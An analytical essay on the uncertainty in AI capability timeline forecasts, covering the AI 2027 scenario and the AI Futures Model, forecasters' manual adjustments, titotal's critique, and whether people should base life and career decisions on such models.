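The scenario placed the period from full coding automation to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computation and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. A rough calculation without that allowance shows how much the later grades matter. The scenario takes 21 months to reach the start of 2027. At 70% of its pace, this would take 30 months, until October 2027, and at 90% it would take 23 months, until March 2027.

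In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded uplift to software research as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. In November, Lifland and colleagues found that an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 was five months ahead of the scenario. The difference reflects both new evidence from Anthropic and real progress, which cannot be separated without measuring uplift consistently over the whole period.

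## How much uncertainty do the published ranges leave out?

A simulation's 80% interval covers only futures that its equations can produce. If the equations are wrong or leave out something important, the true date will fall outside such intervals more than one time in five. One way to allow for this is to give weights to several models. The variance of the wait, T, then has two parts:

Var(T) = E[Var(T | M)] + Var(E[T | M])

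Here M is the model. E[Var(T | M)] is the average variance within the models, which is the only part a simulation of one model can show. Var(E[T | M]) is the variance between the models' average waits.

Suppose a forecaster finds two models equally plausible. One gives an average wait of 6 years and the other 11, and both are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 3 years. Either model alone has an 80% interval 7.7 years wide, and combining them widens it to 10.2 years. The chance of arrival within five years changes much more, from 2% under the slower model to 20% under the combination.

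### Rebuilding the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Model gives a rare measure of structural uncertainty because largely the same team had forecast the same milestone with different equations eight months earlier. With Lifland's median inputs, the date for a Superhuman Coder (SC) moved from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures Project breaks down this five-year shift roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
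|---|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year | Inputs |
| Slower projected growth in computation and staff | 1 year | Inputs |
| Less benefit from AI before the SC | 2 years | Equations, including a coding error |
| Experiments need computation as well as labor | 1 year | Equations |

New measurements account for little of this. The clearest contribution is 0.6 years, which comes from time horizons at an 80% success rate having grown more slowly than the old inputs predicted. Even that figure excludes Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at a 50% success rate.

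The largest change concerned diminishing returns. In the old equations, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. But faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Suppose research effort has long doubled every year, and AI then suddenly doubles it. If software efficiency depends on cumulative effort, progress is twice as fast at first, but only 1.33 times as fast after one year and 1.14 times after two. After five years, the company has made six years of progress at the original pace, compared with ten under the old equations.

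The old model also overestimated how much AI would help on the way to a superhuman coder (SC). About half of that overestimate came from the coding error that titotal found, and the rest from an optimistic choice of curve.

These figures compare single runs with every input set to its median, but the medians of the full simulations also moved by about five years. The new model gave a 9% chance of an SC before the date at which the old model's chance reached 50%.

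The size of the shift depends on the starting point. The shift would be three and a quarter years if measured from September 2028, the date the old model's exponential version gave. The comparison also starts from the original April forecast, but corrections had since moved that forecast's median 27 months later, so less than three years of the shift came after them.

Comparing the two versions of the AI 2027 model would not have revealed how uncertain the equations were, because both used the same method to calculate AI's help with research, which was the part that changed most. With Lifland's inputs, their medians were only 16 months apart, in August 2027 and December 2028, but that agreement is little evidence for the method they shared.

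AI Futures Project reports that in 2025, improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. But in 2026, new data and revised inputs drove the largest changes.

### Varying the equations as well as the inputs

Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, recommend varying every uncertain part of a model at once, including its equations. Three of them did this for estimates of how much land farmers will irrigate. Once they allowed for uncertainty about population growth, the spread of irrigation and the equation linking the two, the estimates varied more than fivefold.

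They contrast this approach with a 2020 forecast of 510,000 COVID-19 deaths in the United Kingdom if nobody took any action. The modelers' uncertainty analysis varied only one parameter and gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000. A reader could easily mistake that range for the full uncertainty about the epidemic.

Adding detail to a model doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. Saltelli and colleagues describe a US government model of a nuclear waste site with 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters. One key input, the time water would take to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of 1,000, so the rest of the detail hardly mattered. Lifland's 80% interval for the time horizon a superhuman coder (SC) needs was even wider, with an upper end 14,400 times the lower end, though a superexponential curve makes the SC arrival date much less sensitive to this input.

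The AI Futures Model varies the bend in the time-horizon trend and the method of setting the compute requirement, but every run uses the same research equations and the same basic milestones.

Every run assumes the same link between excelling at AI research and matching top experts in other fields. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. Tadepalli points out that people who expect long timelines usually dispute this link, and more runs of the same model cannot represent their view.

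Tadepalli also argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In Ryan Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment compute from its trend level would speed up overall progress 1.24-fold, even if AI helped researchers no more than before. The AI Futures Model leaves out this response because it projects compute separately from AI's effect on research. A forecaster could add the response to the model, but only after someone had thought of it.

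### Adjusting the results by hand

Forecasters often allow for factors missing from a model by adjusting its output instead of its equations. The table lists the main adjustments that Lifland and Halstead made in December 2025 and August 2026.

| Factor missing from the model | Expected effect | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown mistakes | Later Automated Coder (AC) | Lifland moved the median later, and Halstead lowered the probabilities |
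| Shortages of training data | Later AC | Lifland moved the median later |
| Automated chip design, chip production and wider economy | Shorter takeoff | Lifland raised the chance of takeoff within three years from 43% to 60%, and Halstead capped its length in most runs |
| A shift to research that needs less computation | Shorter takeoff | Lifland raised the chance of takeoff within one year from 26% to 30%, partly for this reason |
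| Hidden delays in research | Fewer very short takeoffs | Halstead set a six-month minimum in a quarter of runs |

Lifland's December 2025 adjustment moved his median for the AC from late 2030 to mid-2032 and gave him an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085. The gap between the median and the 90th percentile grew from about 31 years to more than 52, so judgment applied after the simulation added over 20 years to the gap.

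#### How much trust do the adjustments imply?

Halstead's adjustment gives a rough indication of how far to trust the model. AI Futures Project reports that Halstead cut the model's chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and its chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. A forecaster would get the same result by giving the model 80% of the weight and an alternative view the other 20%:

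0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

The alternative here gives a 20% chance of an AC by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Other combinations would also fit, but the model can't have more than 86% of the weight in any of them, because even an alternative that gave no chance of an AC by 2030 would need a 14% weight to bring the total down to 60%.

Halstead did not do this calculation, and the reasons for the adjustment pointed in both directions. Halstead expected more spending on AI than the model assumed, and early test results suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched expert humans at research taste on checkable tasks, which both favor an earlier date. But AI systems might be too unreliable or too poorly aligned to replace programmers even after their technical skills were good enough, and unknown problems also seemed more likely to cause delay. The adjustment's round numbers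 combine all these reasons, so nobody can work out how much each contributed.

The gap between a model and a forecaster can be far larger. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put predictions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into Epoch AI's model. With inputs from the superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly in a survey, the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75%. By the calculation used for Halstead, they could have given the model a weight of at most about 7%. For the subject experts, the chance was 65% in the model and 16% in the survey, which allows a weight of at most 25%. But both groups supplied only some of the inputs, so they may have disagreed with the other inputs rather than with the model's equations.

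#### Do unknown mistakes make forecasts too early?

Lifland and Halstead both treated unknown mistakes as a reason to expect a later date. Lifland had done the same in April 2025, when his own median for a superhuman coder (SC) was 2030 and the benchmarks-and-gaps model gave December 2028. By the end of that year, he thought 2030 looked more accurate. But no SC had arrived, so he was comparing 2030 with newer forecasts rather than an outcome.

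In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Under the model's definitions, such an AI must also be an AC. Lifland was therefore giving better than even odds to an AC arriving by the end of 2027, which his December 2025 forecast had put at a little over 10%. His adjustment had moved that forecast away from the date he now favors.

Past errors have made forecast dates both too early and too late. Most corrections to the AI 2027 model moved its dates later, but Cotra and Davidson had underestimated algorithmic progress, which made their dates too late. This record supports a wider distribution more clearly than a later median. Kokotajlo made this kind of adjustment in December 2025, keeping the model's median and adding probability to both ends.

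#### Deliberate slowdowns

Until August 2026, AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some forecasters had assumed the opposite. The group now forecasts what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who wants the probability that an AC will exist by 2030 must therefore also estimate how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

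### What does the simulation still contribute?

AI Futures Project argues that a model makes explicit the reasoning a forecaster would otherwise do privately. It also finds that models help show which arguments matter most, and its best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. The group does not ask anyone to trust the model completely. Kokotajlo considers it the best available model of AI research automation, but writes that he doesn't trust it much on timelines and even less on takeoff.

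The simulations influenced the people who built them. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 in April 2025. He moved it to 2033 in July, partly because of corrections to the AI 2027 model, and to 2035 in November after seeing early results from the new one. Kokotajlo also deferred to the new model over an intuition that favored earlier dates. These changes show that the adjustments were not simply a way of returning to a forecast chosen in advance, though they don't show that the new forecasts were better.

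A published model also lets outsiders find mistakes. titotal ran the AI 2027 equations backward and found that they implied an absurd uplift for 2022. An intuitive forecast of 2027 might contain an equally serious error, but critics would have no equations to test. The adjustments bring back some of this problem. In December, for example, Kokotajlo mentioned private information that favored an earlier date and planned to account for it within a few months, but readers could not examine that information.

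The simulation contributes least to the late end of the forecast. It can combine measured trends with planned spending for the next few years, but for the 2060s and later, the forecaster's doubts about the model matter more than the input ranges, as Lifland's change from 2062 to 2085 shows.

### Should people base decisions on these forecasts?

In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal argues that a model should have strong conceptual justification or have passed tests against existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and that the AI 2027 model met neither condition. titotal accepts rough models as an intellectual exercise, but objects to presenting one as rigorous research, attaching it to a dramatic story and, above all, basing life decisions on it.

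titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, on the grounds that precise dates would only encourage overconfidence. The critique instead recommends plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, and warns against actions that would do serious harm if the person taking them turned out to be badly wrong.

The forecasters replied that the alternative to modeling is intuition alone, and that intuition combined with a model is better. They compared their work with war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help armed forces prepare even though nobody expects the games to predict how a war would go. They also argued that nobody can avoid forecasting. For example, law school costs a lot up front and pays off over a whole career, so it is a worse choice if AGI is near. A student who enrolls without considering AI is in effect assuming that AGI is far away.

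Lifland added that "extreme uncertainty" is too vague to plan around, because different readings of it lead to different plans. If it means that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance for the next decade is 1%. If it means taking the views of AI company staff seriously along with everyone else's, the chance is much higher.

#### When does the exact probability matter?

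Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L if AI arrives by a certain date. It is worthwhile, on average, if the probability of arrival by then exceeds C ÷ L. Corrections to the AI 2027 model lowered its probability of a superhuman coder (SC) by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. This changes the decision only for precautions that cost between 30% and 55% of the loss they prevent. A precaution that costs 10% of the loss is worthwhile at either probability, and one that costs 80% is worthwhile at neither.

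titotal's advice therefore works well for cheap precautions, and for expensive ones that no plausible forecast would justify. It is harder to apply when plausible forecasts fall on both sides of C ÷ L. One reader suggested judging each plan by its worst expected result across a set of plausible probability distributions. This avoids choosing a single distribution, but the answer then depends on which distributions are in the set, and somebody must decide whether to include one as extreme as the AI 2027 forecast.

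Another reader rejected the claim that a flawed model is better than none. He cited the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a paper that supporters of austerity used in the 2010s and that became much less convincing after critics found a spreadsheet error. These cases show that people can do harm by trusting a number too much, but not that the same people would have decided better using intuition.

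#### The case for using flawed models

A writer on AI governance agreed with many of titotal's technical criticisms but not with the conclusion. The writer argued that most people do too little in response to AI progress, and that the decisions readers of AI 2027 described were mostly reasonable hedges, such as saving more, moving into AI safety work, or delaying a doctorate or having children. The possible harm from these choices varies more than this suggests. A person can usually begin a doctorate later, but some people who delay having children will be unable to have them.

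The argument is stronger for careers in AI policy, where a compromise may work badly whether AGI arrives early or late. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might look for a government job immediately, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. Because the best plans differ so much, even weak evidence about the date can be useful. Someone who waits for a well-tested model may also miss the chance to act.

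A commenter who had spent over a decade in technology forecasting thought such reports were most useful when people used the models to explore what follows from different assumptions and find out where they disagree, rather than simply believing the conclusions. Saltelli and colleagues likewise consider models good for exploring questions but dangerous for asserting answers. They argue that describing several reasonable sets of assumptions can help decision-makers as much as numerical results, and that experts should be willing to tell a politician when a question has no numerical answer.

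In April 2025, the AI 2027 forecasters could have followed this advice by publishing two central dates, January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028 for exponential growth, with the case for each. Readers would have seen how much the date depended on the growth curve. The comparison would still have left out December 2031, because the forecasters had not yet noticed that their equations ignored diminishing returns.
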